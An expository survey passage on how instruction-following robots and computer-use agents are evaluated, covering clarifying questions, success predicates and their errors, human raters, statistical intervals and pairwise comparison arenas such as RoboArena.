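A robot can decide whether to ask a clarifying question by considering what it would do with the answer as well as how uncertain it is. If an instruction could refer to either of two identical cups, the robot has one bit of uncertainty, but asking which one the speaker means gains nothing because either will do. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared their method, REVOIR, which uses this rule, with methods that ask questions to reduce uncertainty. On ambiguous factual questions, with GPT-5.4-mini as the language model, the uncertainty-based methods gave answers of similar quality but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions.

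REVOIR was also tested on simulated household tasks in which the user has unstated preferences, such as wanting non-dairy milk. With examples of other users' preferences to learn from, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. An earlier model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about six points better than a system that always asks. The examples probably explain that lead, because without them REVOIR only matched that system, though it asked an eleventh as many questions. All the users were simulated, and real people may give less helpful answers.

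Asking a question is less useful when the user can easily correct a mistake. If the robot moves the wrong cup, the user can say "no, the other one" and lose only a few seconds, but pouring coffee into the wrong cup is harder to undo. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let users correct answers afterwards, REVOIR asked fewer questions and needed fewer questions and corrections combined, while the other methods needed more.

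Language models don't follow the rule reliably on their own. Pathak and Krishna found that the models they tested asked about as often when the cost of a question quadrupled, and that a model's stated confidence did not indicate whether its diagnosis was right. They recommend basing the decision on measured accuracy instead. Derner's system uses 432 labelled household instructions to convert ten answers and a set of graded scores from a model into probabilities. On new household instructions its average cost was 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for the same models given ordinary prompts, given prompts that stated the costs, or run as unguarded planning agents. The comparison somewhat favours the system, because the alternatives had no labelled examples and Derner decided how to choose the final version after seeing test results. The tests also used only written instructions, with no robot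 moving.

A good question must also be easy to answer. In *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain*, Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026) point out that a question that separates the candidates efficiently can still confuse the user, and that a wrong or uncertain answer leads to more questions. If the candidates are two cups, for example, "The blue one or the red one?" is easier to answer than a question about their diameters.

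Policies trained by imitation can't learn to ask questions from ordinary robot demonstrations, which contain none. DeepMind's agents couldn't practise asking during reinforcement learning either, because the setter's requests were replayed from recordings and no one could answer. *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a vision-language-action model to ask questions, such as whether the user needs a small cup or a large one. A language model with access to hidden information from the simulator supplies the reward.

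A separate classifier can also decide when to ask. *Grounded Language Learning with Uncertain Instructions*, an early student project by Rao, Hatch and Yuan, combined such a classifier with imitation-trained agents in a simple grid world where half of the instructions were ambiguous. The average success rate rose from 70.3% to 74.0%, compared with 81.0% for agents trained and tested only on clear instructions.

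A question also helps only if the policy acts on the answer. Most of these results come from systems that plan in text or choose among ready-made actions, where an answer such as "the red one" directly changes the plan. A vision-language-action model that reaches for the ketchup when asked for the milk may well reach for the blue cup after being told "the red one".

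## Writing success down as a rule

A programmer writes a *success predicate* so that a simulator can score a task such as "put the cup near the plate". The predicate is a test that checks the state of the environment and returns success or failure. Such tests are easy to write in a simulator because it stores the exact position of every object and records which objects are touching. *X2Real Technical Report* (X Square Robot, 2026) describes a benchmark in which the test reads this data directly, while the policy receives only its normal observations.

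### A test for the cup and the plate

The designer chooses what to measure, sets a threshold for each measurement, and fixes a time limit. For the table with a blue cup, a red cup and a plate, the test might look like this:

```
NEAR       = 0.10    # largest gap between cup and plate, in metres
MAX_TILT   = 15      # degrees from upright
TIME_LIMIT = 60      # seconds

function placed(cup, world):
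    gap = horizontal_distance(cup.centre, world.plate.centre)
          - cup.radius - world.plate.radius
    return gap <= NEAR
       and touching(cup, world.table)
       and tilt(cup) <= MAX_TILT
       and not touching(cup, world.gripper)

function test(policy, world):
    while world.time < TIME_LIMIT:
        world.step(policy.action(world.cameras))
    world.wait(1 second)
    return placed(world.blue_cup, world) or placed(world.red_cup, world)
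```

Both cups must start more than 10 cm from the plate, or a robot that never moves would pass. The pause at the end gives a wobbling cup time to fall over. Guo and colleagues also wait in RoboInF, running the simulator for another 250 steps after the robot's last action. Stopping at the first success would save time but might pass an attempt in which a cup topples a moment later.

This test can accept failures and reject successes. If the arm knocks the red cup onto the floor while carrying the blue one, then sets the blue cup down 4 cm from the plate, all four conditions hold and the test wrongly accepts the rollout. If the robot instead places the blue cup on a folded napkin beside the plate, the cup is touching the napkin rather than the table, so the test wrongly rejects the rollout. The designer could drop the condition about the table, but then a rollout that left the blue cup balanced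 on top of the red one would pass.

The 10 cm threshold also suits only one of the three people in the shared kitchen, because the strictest wants a tighter threshold and the most lenient wants a looser one.

DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team had the same difficulty with "lift". *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022) describes the team's *scripted probe tasks*, each of which combines an instruction written by researchers with a programmed test. For "lift", the designer has to specify how high the object must go and whether that height should depend on the object. Raising a pencil by 5 cm clearly lifts it, but raising one end of a long plank by 5 cm may not. The team found that these tests took a lot of work to write, needed constant refinement, and covered few of the things people ask for. Tests were especially hard to write for questions such as "what are you looking at right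 now?"

A probe task can also be a misleading target. The team points out that someone could build an agent that moves objects well enough to pass but can't use language at all. Scores on probe tasks poorly matched people's judgements of the agents, particularly once the agents were fairly competent.

### Checking the tests against people

In *PROVE*, Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often such tests are wrong in RoboCasa365, a benchmark of simulated kitchens. People labelled 6,500 rollouts of one policy, covering 65 short actions such as placing an object or closing a door. The benchmark's predicates matched these labels on 69.1% of the rollouts, accepting 22.3% of the failures and rejecting 37.2% of the successes.

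Some wrongly accepted rollouts are easy to understand. A mug lying on its side under a coffee dispenser passed because it was close to the dispenser and the gripper had moved away. A robot asked to lower the heat under a kettle turned the knob up, but passed because the setting was still within the range that the test counted as low. A blender lid passed because it touched the blender, although it left part of the opening uncovered.

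PROVE, the alternative that Lyu and colleagues propose, writes a new set of conditions for each scene. It uses a vision-language model in four steps:

1. The model turns the instruction into at most four physical conditions.
2. It revises them using images of the starting scene and the target object. For example, it can remove a requirement to close a cabinet door that was open from the start.
3. An image generator edits the starting scene to show what success might look like, and the model uses the result to make the conditions more precise about position and support.
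4. The model checks the finished conditions against images from the last second of the rollout, taken at six moments by three cameras. The rollout succeeds only if the images confirm every condition.

With only the first step before the check, PROVE agreed with people on 82.5% of the rollouts. Adding the second step raised agreement to 87.9%, and adding the third raised it to 96.8%. This is about how often people agree with each other: a second annotator matched the first on 95.4% of a sample of 1,000. PROVE leaves the generated image out of the final check because the image shows only one of many acceptable results. Including it lowered agreement to 90.4%.

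Most of the improvement comes from writing the conditions down first, and little from the choice of model. GPT-6.1 Sol's verdicts matched people's on 86.1% of rollouts when it judged them directly and on 96.9% when it followed PROVE's steps. A much smaller model did almost as well with the same steps.

The researchers then ran four other policies from the same 6,500 starting points:

| Policy | Success by the built-in predicates (%) | Success by PROVE (%) |
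|---|---|---|
| Awomo-0.5I | 86.8 | 46.3 |
| RLDX-1 | 70.0 | 40.1 |
| PRTS | 66.1 | 43.9 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 53.1 | 41.1 |

PROVE and the predicates gave different verdicts on 8,677 of these 26,000 rollouts. Annotators who saw neither verdict watched all 8,677 and agreed with PROVE on 95.4%. RLDX-1 fell from second place to last, although its one-point gap to GR00T N1.5 is smaller than PROVE's error rate. The annotators did not review the rollouts on which PROVE and the predicates matched, and both may be wrong on some of those.

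It would be convenient if the predicates' errors were about the same for every policy, because researchers could then correct the scores. Let $p$ be the true success rate, $r$ the share of successes that the test rejects, and $q$ the share of failures that it accepts. The measured success rate is

$$m = p(1-r) + (1-p)\,q.$$

With the first policy's error rates, $r = 0.372$ and $q = 0.223$, even a perfect policy would score only 62.8%. Three of the four policies in the table scored higher, so the error rates must depend on the policy. The direction of the bias also changes. The predicates give the first policy a success rate of about 46%, while people counted 58%, but for the other four policies the predicates' rates are 12 to 40 points above PROVE's. The test will greatly overstate the success of a policy that often produces near misses of a kind it doesn't measure.

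A wrong test also matters if a policy is trained on its results. Lyu and colleagues trained a smaller model, PROVE-Lite, to reproduce PROVE's judgements and used it as a reward on 15 tasks. The success rate was 54.6% with this reward, 52.0% when the reward came from the predicates, and 56.6% when failures earned partial credit for being close. PROVE also evaluated the final rollouts, so the comparison may favour the policies trained with PROVE-Lite.

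### Valid results that fail the test

Weak policies can hide faults in a benchmark, because they seldom get far enough for the details of the test to matter. Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *On Agentic Manipulation Policies*, found many such faults when they tested a strong system on RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated tasks. Their system, AMP1, uses a general-purpose AI model that takes in images from the robot's cameras and writes code to move the arm, without any training on demonstrations. With Google's Gemini 4 Argon as the model, AMP1 succeeded in 1,027 of 1,200 trials, or 85.6%.

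The researchers examined all 173 failures. In 44, the final scene satisfied the instruction but the test rejected it. Counting these as successes raises the success rate to 89.3%. Another 77 failures involved objects that an ordinary grasp could not hold, such as a pomegranate wider than the gripper could open. AMP1's mistakes caused 47, and the AI provider's safety filter ended the remaining 5.

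The faulty tests resemble the one for the cup and the napkin:

| Task | What the robot did | Why the test rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Put recyclable cartons on a box | Placed both cartons on top | It checked whether they were inside the box, which was closed |
| Move a banana to a plate of bagels | Placed it on the bagels | It required the banana to touch the plate |
| Pick up a blue pitcher | Raised it 8.5 to 12.8 cm | Its 5 cm lift check did not register the lift |
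| Stack white mugs | Nested one mug deep inside another | The upper mug's bounding box reached below the base of the lower mug |

The carton task was impossible to pass, and AMP1 failed all ten trials. Most of the other tests were possible to pass but too narrow, so an agent could pass a task in one trial and fail it in the next.

The corrected figure of 89.3% is probably a little too high. The researchers were auditing their own system, and they checked only its failures, so their correction could only raise the score. Had they also checked the successes, they might have found some that a person would reject, as Lyu and colleagues did in RoboCasa365.

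Hidden requirements can also give an advantage to systems that have learned what the test accepts. In LIBERO, the instructions don't specify how far a drawer must open or which side of the stove is its front. AMP1 trailed one competitor there, but only on the Goal suite, where most of its failed attempts ended with it wrongly classifying the task as complete. The competitor used a policy trained on demonstrations that pass LIBERO's tests, so it could learn these requirements even though the instructions omit them.

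AMP1 learned a hidden requirement when the researchers gave it a memory and let it practise. In one mahjong task, it had to stand a tile at the end of a row, but it wasn't told that the tile had to be the right way up. It compared a failed attempt with a successful one and recorded the requirement as a rule. It also learned when to open its gripper, and its success rate on new layouts rose from 10% to 100%. The rule about the tile is useful if the user wants it the right way up, but this kind of practice would teach the system an arbitrary requirement just as readily.

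RoboLab-120 also has three versions of each instruction, all judged by the same test. The vague version leaves out explicit names or properties of objects, and the specific version states them. With Gemini 4 Argon, AMP1 succeeded in 84.0% of trials with vague wording, 85.6% with the default and 87.1% with specific wording. Policies trained on demonstrations were much more sensitive to wording. With vague wording, π0.5's success rate fell from 28.0% to 15.2%, and FLUX 3 Action's from 42.9% to 28.4%.

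Using the same test makes the three scores comparable, but it also makes the scores for vague instructions harder to interpret. A vague instruction may allow results that the specific one rules out, and a test written for one intended result would reject them. Some of the drop could therefore come from reasonable interpretations the designer didn't have in mind. AMP1's steady scores suggest that this was rare, since it usually reached the intended result even from the vague wording.

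### When the final scene is not enough

Suppose the instruction is "carry the bottle around the left side of the divider". A robot that goes around the right side can leave the bottle in the same place. A test that uses only the final state can't distinguish the two attempts, however its thresholds are set. The test needs a record of the path the bottle took.

RoboInF, the benchmark by Guo and colleagues, keeps such a record. Each rollout receives two results. Task success, $T$, depends only on the final state. Joint success, $J$, also requires the robot to have met every other condition in the instruction:

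$$J = T \wedge C_1 \wedge C_2 \wedge \dots \wedge C_m$$

Each $C_k$ is another predicate, which may use the path of an object, the order in which buttons switched on, or the place where the gripper touched a lid. The researchers trained π0.5 and a world-action model called OpenWAM on the benchmark's demonstrations. (This OpenWAM is not the Stanford model of the same name.) The table gives success rates on four of the eight tasks, in per cent:

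| Task | Condition beyond the final state | π0.5, $T$ | π0.5, $J$ | OpenWAM, $T$ | OpenWAM, $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shake a bottle | Three shakes of the requested kind | 99.0 | 1.9 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Carry a bottle past a divider | Requested route and arm | 100.0 | 45.6 | 92.1 | 62.3 |
| Press three buttons | Requested order and arm | 92.6 | 62.0 | 71.3 | 1.9 |
| Sort blocks into bins | Requested order | 99.1 | 97.2 | 83.3 | 74.1 |

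Across all eight tasks, π0.5 averaged 79.3% task success and 52.4% joint success, while OpenWAM averaged 70.0% and 34.0%. A robot can pass the shaking task without ever shaking the bottle, because the final state shows only that the robot is holding the bottle in the right pose.

Joint success still depends on thresholds that somebody chose. The shaking test requires exactly three cycles, though many people would accept four. The requirement is achievable, since the program that produced the demonstrations met it for every version of the instruction in 84% of the candidate scenes. But the scores near zero don't distinguish a robot that miscounted from one that never moved the bottle.

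Researchers working on instructed navigation met this problem years earlier, when their measures of success didn't check whether the agent followed the described route. In the Room-to-Room benchmark of 2018, an agent succeeded if it stopped within three metres of the goal, whatever route it took. Success weighted by path length, a widely used score from the same year, gives a failed run 0 and a successful run the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the agent's route, up to a maximum of 1. If the instruction describes a 20-metre route to a place that can be reached in 10 metres, an agent that follows it scores 0.5 and one that takes the shortest route scores 1. From 2019, researchers added scores that compare the agent's path with the path the instruction describes. These scores need a reference path, which an instruction such as "put the cup near the plate" doesn't supply.

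### Desktop and web agents

Software agents have the same problem, although a computer's state is as easy to read as a simulator's. *OSWorld* is a benchmark of 369 tasks for agents that operate a computer. Each task starts a virtual machine in a prepared state, gives the agent an instruction, and runs a script at the end to check the result, for example by comparing a spreadsheet with a correct copy. The script doesn't check the agent's steps, so an agent may edit the spreadsheet with code instead of clicking through menus.

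The research group Epoch AI reviewed every task except eight that need Google Drive, using a version that followed a major update in July 2025. It found serious errors in about 10% of them. One task asks for rental cars available "from the 10th to the 11th of next month", but the script also requires a pickup and return time of 12 p.m. Another asks the agent to "zoom out a little bit" in a spreadsheet magnified to 260%, and the script accepts any lower value, including an unreadable 10%.

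Many more instructions were ambiguous without being clearly wrong. In one task, the agent must align "the first textbox" on three slides, which could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it. On two of the slides, several boxes form a group, so it is also unclear what counts as the first. One of Epoch AI's two reviewers thought this made the task unfair, while the other thought the intended reading was the best guess. The reviewers tended to find instructions clearer when they knew the conventions for that kind of work. They gave no estimate of how many tasks are too ambiguous, but they note that people succeeded at 72% of the original tasks, so ambiguity can have caused people to fail at most 28% of them.

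Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, checked 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks and judged 15.3% of the verdicts wrong. In 16 cases the agent had done what the task asked, and in 7 the task was broken. The errors depended on what the script examined:

| Benchmark | What the script examines | Failures checked | Agent had succeeded | Task was broken |
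|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Final state of the machine and its applications | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | Text of the answer, web address, page contents | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | The same, plus images | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | Answer compared with a reference answer | 23 | 0 | 5 |
| WorkArena | Records in a business database | 24 | 0 | 0 |

It makes sense that the audit found no errors in WorkArena, because a field in a database either has the requested value or doesn't. But with only 24 cases, the true error rate could be above 10%. The overall figure is also uncertain because reviewers disagreed. Two groups of people and two AI models each reviewed the same 104 cases, and the share of verdicts they called wrong ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%. Like the RoboLab audit, this one covered only failures.

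Other work on WebArena supports this result. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) reviewed all 165 tasks in a shorter version of the benchmark and found a consistent gap between measured and observed performance. *WebChoreArena* (2025) reports that vague instructions in WebArena often led to reasonable answers that the scripts marked as failures.

WebChoreArena told its task writers to remove ambiguity from both the instructions and the scoring. It accepts that real users give ambiguous instructions but puts reliable scoring first. This is sensible for a benchmark of tedious web chores, though its scores are therefore weak evidence of how an agent handles a vague request.

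*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) keeps some of the gaps and gives the agent a simulated user to ask about them. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, and the scripts check the final state of each task against an average of 27 points. AI models judge only what a script can't easily measure, such as whether an email suits its context, and their judgments account for 11.5% of the total score.

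OSWorld 2.0 also looked for scripts that accepted wrong results or penalised acceptable ones. If a task asked for the shortest walking route but the script checked only the places along the way, an agent could pass with a driving route. Other scripts could penalise a harmless difference in formatting. Where the range of acceptable results was too wide to check, its developers rewrote the instruction or removed the task.

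### Why researchers keep using predicates

Despite these errors, a predicate takes almost no effort to run once someone has written it. A laboratory can test a policy in thousands of simulated scenes at once and repeat the test after every change to the network. A predicate also always gives the same final state the same verdict, whereas careful annotators disagreed on about 5% of the RoboCasa365 rollouts. Simulated results can carry over to real robots too. In X2Real, whose designers matched the simulator closely to the hardware, simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.84 for a model trained only on real data.

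Predicates can also measure things that cameras miss. PROVE's remaining errors were mostly about whether an appliance had started or a door had closed completely, where the evidence may be a gap of a millimetre. A simulator records the door's exact angle. A physical robot usually lacks that information, so it needs either extra sensors for the predicate or a judgement from images instead.

Finally, anyone can read a predicate and find out why it failed. Bagherieh and colleagues traced the carton failures to a check for the inside of a closed box, and someone can now correct that check. But correcting a test also changes the benchmark. OSWorld's July 2025 update changed most of its instructions and scripts, and its developers have since changed about another 10% of the instructions. Epoch AI points out that an agent's score can rise simply because a task that was impossible has become possible.

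## Asking people whether the agent succeeded

People can watch a robot set a cup beside a plate and decide whether it followed the instruction without first setting a threshold for "near", so their judgements are useful even when a predicate is hard to write. Researchers ask people to instruct an agent live and judge it on the spot, rate recordings of its rollouts, or compare two policies on the same task.

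### Judging an agent live

DeepMind's team treats live interaction as the gold standard for evaluating its Playhouse agents because it is closest to how people would use them. A person plays the setter, the agent plays the solver, and the person judges each attempt. For each agent, the team ran about 2,200 five-minute episodes, which took more than 180 hours of people's time.

The results are hard to compare because people choose their own instructions. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* reports that they tend to give somewhat easier instructions to less competent agents. Suppose a strong agent succeeds on 80% of easy instructions and 50% of hard ones, and a weak agent on 60% and 20%. If each gets equal numbers of easy and hard instructions, they score 65% and 40%. If people instead give the weak agent four easy instructions for every hard one, it scores 52%, and the gap shrinks from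 25 points to 13. Scores also vary from person to person, and between sessions with the same person. The agent also has to respond in real time, which ruled out the team's largest agent.

The team used Spearman's rank correlation to check whether two automatic measures could replace live evaluation. The correlation is 1 if two measures put the agents in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Scores on scripted probe tasks had a correlation of 0.64 with live evaluation. Behaviour cloning optimises the log probability that an agent gives to human actions, and this measure, calculated on held-out recordings, had a correlation of 0.46.

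Prediction loss is a poor measure of whether an agent will succeed because it gives every recorded action the same weight. Many of the actions in the Playhouse recordings are "do nothing", and a grasp may occur only once in an interaction. Suppose one step in a 100-step recording determines which of two cups the arm reaches for, and small errors elsewhere are harmless. Policy A gives the operator's action 99% probability at the 99 routine steps and 50% at the deciding step. Policy B gives it 97% at the routine steps and 99% at the deciding step. Policy A has the lower average loss, 0.017 against 0.030, but it reaches for the wrong cup half the time. Prediction loss also stopped distinguishing between the better agents, whose losses clustered near the lowest achievable value.

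### The Standardised Test Suite

DeepMind's Standardised Test Suite (STS) gives every agent the same requests by taking them from recordings of people playing together. It has four steps:

1. **Choose a scenario.** The researchers searched a month of recorded play that they had kept out of training. They picked ten scenarios in each of 16 categories, such as lifting objects or answering yes-or-no questions, and included easy and hard ones in each.
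2. **Replay the context.** The computer replays the start of the episode and forces the agent to repeat the human solver's actions. The agent observes everything up to a chosen point, for instance the moment when the setter gives the instruction.
3. **Hand over control.** The agent then acts on its own for a fixed time. It does this ten times per scenario, which produces 1,600 recordings.
4. **Rate the result.** Annotators watch the videos, skipping through them as they like, and place one marker at the first success or the first failure. If the agent fails before it succeeds, they mark the failure.

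An agent's score is the share of its recordings that annotators mark as successes. In one scenario, the instruction was to touch the candle to the right of a yellow candle with a pillow. One agent picked up the yellow candle and touched it to a cushion. It moved purposefully and touched one object with another, but anyone who had read the instruction could see the mistake.

The fourth step is stricter than many users would be. If a robot lifts the wrong cup, puts it back and then moves the right one, an annotator may mark the attempt as a failure even though the user would be satisfied.

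STS scores correlated with live evaluation at 0.81, the highest of the three measures. The published p-values imply that the comparison with the automatic measures covered only about 19 agents. With so few agents, the rough 95% intervals are 0.55 to 0.93 for the STS and 0.25 to 0.85 for scripted tasks, so the STS's advantage over scripted tasks is likely but not certain.

The saving in labour is clearer. Evaluating an agent took less than a sixth as many human hours, because watching a clip is quicker than thinking up a request and waiting for the agent to carry it out. The team could evaluate 5.5 times as many agents per month with a quarter fewer annotators.

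The method needs an environment that a computer can restore exactly to an earlier state, so it is impractical for real kitchens. The setter also does nothing after the handover, so nobody answers if the agent asks a reasonable question such as "Which cup?"

### What raters get wrong

DeepMind's team checked the annotators by mixing in reference episodes with known labels. The annotators' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on successes and on failures, was close to 90%. If they are right 90% of the time on both, the formula for a faulty predicate's measured success rate becomes $m = 0.1 + 0.8\,p$, where $p$ is again the true rate. A true rate of 50% gives a measured rate of 50%, 60% gives 58%, and 100% gives 90%. The measured difference between two agents is a fifth smaller than the true difference, so detecting it takes about 1.6 times as many rollouts ($1/0.8^2$).

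Balanced accuracy can also hide whether raters are strict or lenient. All three groups in this table have a balanced accuracy of 90%:

| Raters | Successes they recognise (%) | Failures they recognise (%) | Score of a 50% agent (%) | Score of a 60% agent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 90 | 90 | 50 | 58 |
| Strict | 81 | 99 | 41 | 49 |
| Lenient | 99 | 81 | 59 | 67 |

The gap between the agents is eight points in every row, so any one of these groups would rank them correctly. But if strict raters judge the better agent and lenient raters judge the worse one, the scores are 49% and 59%, and the ranking reverses. Having the same raters judge a shuffled mix of both agents' recordings avoids this, as long as they make the same kinds of mistakes about both.

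People who attempted the STS scenarios themselves scored only about 73% on average, although experts came close to 100%. The team reviewed 100 of the human attempts that annotators had marked as failures, to find out why:

| Source of the problem | What happened | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Player | Made no attempt | 25 |
| Player | Was clumsy or inattentive | 19 |
| Player | Ran out of time | 13 |
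| Player | Could not control the avatar | 2 |
| Annotator | Was strict about what counts as completion | 15 |
| Annotator | Had to judge an ambiguous case | 15 |
| Annotator | Marked a success as a failure by mistake | 11 |

Some strict annotators failed a player for typing an unnecessary chat message, or for leaving a potted plant on its side in a row of objects. Many of the ambiguous cases depended on whether something was pink or off-white. If all 41 of the annotators' cases were really successes, average human performance would be about 84%. The review covered only attempts rated as failures, so it could not find failed attempts that annotators had passed. Either way, 73% is a low standard. The team's best agents had already reached it in 2022, but that does not mean they were as capable as a person who was trying.

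A majority vote can correct careless mistakes. If three raters are each right 90% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 97% of the time. Voting helps less with unclear cases, such as whether an off-white candle counts as white, because all three raters are likely to have the same doubt.

### How much a few trials can show

Even with perfect raters, a small number of rollouts leaves a lot of uncertainty. On a real robot, someone has to put the objects back after every attempt, which limits how many rollouts are practical. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual number at 20 to 30.

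Suppose a robot puts the cup near the plate in 8 of 10 trials. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible true success rates. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ independent trials, its ends are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence.

| Successes | Observed rate (%) | 95% Wilson interval (%) |
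|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 80 | 49 to 94 |
| 20 of 25 | 80 | 61 to 91 |
| 80 of 100 | 80 | 71 to 87 |
| 800 of 1,000 | 80 | 77 to 82 |
| 25 of 25 | 100 | 87 to 100 |

After 8 successes in 10, the robot could plausibly be one that fails half the time. The more familiar method of adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors works badly here. It gives 55% to 105% for 8 of 10, and an interval of zero width for 25 of 25. In a table of results from real robots, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboColosseum*, report several scores of 25 out of 25 as 100% with a standard error of zero, although a policy that fails one time in ten would produce such a score about 7% of the time. (They use Wilson intervals elsewhere in the paper.)

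Comparing two policies is harder still, because both success rates are uncertain. For example, *APT* succeeded in 17 of 20 real-robot attempts with unfamiliar objects, and π0.5 in 11 of 20. By Fisher's exact test, two equally good policies would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time. The result favours *APT* but is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

Repeating a scenario adds less information than trying a new one. The STS has 1,600 recordings per agent, ten for each of 160 scenarios. For an agent that succeeds half the time, 1,600 independent trials would give a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way. If the agent gets the same result every time it repeats a scenario, the repeats add nothing, and the margin is nearly 8 points.

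### Comparing two policies on the same task

A laboratory that tests a policy on a fixed set of tasks has to restore the same objects, lighting and camera angles each time, so it usually tests only a few. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, let evaluators choose any task and scene, and require only that two policies face the same conditions. Evaluators at seven universities used the same model of robot arm and followed this procedure:

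1. The evaluator asks a central server for two policies. The server picks them at random and calls them A and B, so the evaluator doesn't know which policies they are.
2. The evaluator arranges some objects and writes an instruction.
3. A attempts the task, the evaluator puts everything back, and B attempts it.
4. The evaluator gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, says which one they prefer, and explains why.

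The simplest way to turn preferences into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each policy an ability $\theta$ and assumes that

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(\theta_A - \theta_B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_A-\theta_B)}}.$$

A computer finds the abilities that best fit all the recorded preferences. When Badithela and colleagues applied a version of this model to later RoboArena data, the world-action model DreamZero had an ability of 1.23 and π0.5 had 0.64. DreamZero should therefore win about 64% of the comparisons between them, excluding ties.

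This model ignores the task, although a very easy or very hard task reveals little about which policy is better. Atreya and colleagues therefore sort the comparisons into hidden groups $t$ that differ in difficulty:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sum_t \nu_t\; \sigma(\theta_A + \psi_{A,t} - \tau_t)\,\big(1 - \sigma(\theta_B + \psi_{B,t} - \tau_t)\big)$$

Here $\nu_t$ is the share of comparisons in group $t$, $\tau_t$ is the group's difficulty, and $\psi_{A,t}$ adjusts for policy A being unusually good or bad at that kind of task. A wins if it solves the task and B doesn't. The method infers the groups from the preferences alone. With the default of 60 groups, seven policies have 420 values of $\psi$. That is a lot to fit to 612 comparisons, so the method penalises values far from zero.

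To test the rankings, evaluators also scored the other five policies after each comparison, for a total of 4,284 rollouts. The researchers ranked the policies by average progress score and treated this as the true ranking. The RoboArena rankings matched it better than a conventional evaluation with 17 tasks and 44 rollouts per policy, and the version that accounts for difficulty matched it best. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. The test favours RoboArena somewhat, because the true ranking came from the same evaluators, scenes and tasks as the preferences, whereas the conventional evaluation used different ones.

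### What a preference adds, and what it mixes together

Evaluators sometimes preferred one policy when both had made equal progress. In one comparison, both policies moved a computer mouse as asked, but one dropped it and had to pick it up again. In another, both took an object out of a bowl, and the evaluator preferred the policy that put it on the table beside the bowl, calling this more natural. Instructions tend to omit requirements like these, but a preference can reflect them even if nobody listed them beforehand.

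Atreya and colleagues write that this happened regularly. In their data, preferences and progress scores disagreed in 11% of comparisons, including cases where the evaluator preferred the policy with less progress.

However, a preference combines success with speed, smoothness and whatever else the evaluator cares about, in unknown proportions. Suppose that on 60% of tasks, policies A and B both succeed, and evaluators prefer A because it moves more smoothly. On the other 40%, A fails and B succeeds. A wins 60% of the comparisons and ranks first, although B succeeds on every task. Atreya and colleagues recommend reporting both kinds of ranking.

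A preference between two policies also doesn't show whether either succeeded. In one case, both policies failed to put a cloth on a screwdriver, and the evaluator preferred the one that left the cloth close to a banana. In another, both picked up a cup that they should have pushed. The policy that let go afterwards won, while the other kept grabbing the cup.

The choice of task also affects the result, because a policy that infers the task from the scene instead of the instruction may win whenever the evaluator asks for the most obvious task.

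### Larger comparisons in 2026

By July 2026, RoboArena's public data had grown to 3,883 evaluation sessions, according to Claru's *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026). Rankings from a large dataset can still be unreliable, because Bradley–Terry ranks every policy, even those with little evidence. In a ranking of 15 policies by Badithela and colleagues, DreamZero came first after 58 comparisons, and π0.5 second after 564. The fourth-place policy had been in only eight comparisons, and its margin of error ranged from second place to fourteenth.

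AnyRank, their alternative, leaves policies tied until there is enough evidence to separate them. It tests every pair of policies and updates the results after each rollout, using a kind of p-value that stays valid no matter when the researcher stops. When it settles one pair, it reassigns that pair's allowance for error to the undecided pairs. The method keeps the chance of any wrong ordering below a chosen limit, here 10%. Even with all the available data on RoboArena's original seven policies, it couldn't separate three of them from one another.

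Badithela and colleagues also call some Bradley–Terry rankings incorrect because they contradict AnyRank. The methods disagree partly because AnyRank ranked the policies by average progress and Bradley–Terry ranked them by preference. The Bradley–Terry order of the middle policies also changed between 2,450 and 5,106 evaluations, which is a stronger objection to those rankings.

Open participation created another problem. *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena* (Pertsch, June 2026) reported some evidence that participants had manipulated the benchmark. According to the blog post *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, some teams that volunteered as evaluators often left their assigned evaluations unfinished. Missing results can distort a ranking if they aren't missing at random. For example, a policy that wins half its comparisons appears to win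 57% if a quarter of its losses go unrecorded. Hiding the policies' names may not prevent this, because teams host their own policies and could in principle tell when one is running. RoboArena's leaderboard now flags policies with few evaluations.

RoboColosseum, from November 2026, applies the same method on a larger scale with hired operators. They made 5,699 blind comparisons in 41 days at 124 sites, including homes, food courts and factories. They tested five vision-language-action models and three general-purpose AI models, including GPT-6 Astra. The operators still recorded which policy they preferred, but the main ranking is based on whether each policy succeeded. It assumes that policy $p$ succeeds at task $t$ with probability $\sigma(\theta_p - \beta_t)$, where $\theta_p$ is the policy's ability and $\beta_t$ is the task's difficulty. If both policies succeed, the task was probably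 easy, and if both fail, it was probably hard. A model based only on wins and losses would treat both results as ties.

Each task was used for only one comparison, so its two outcomes are weak evidence of its difficulty. The ranking therefore also uses the operators' ratings of difficulty, from 1 to 10. Operators recorded the ratings together with the results, so a task may have seemed harder because both policies had just failed at it. The success rate fell from 30.7% on tasks rated 1 to 4 to 0.4% on tasks rated 9 or 10.

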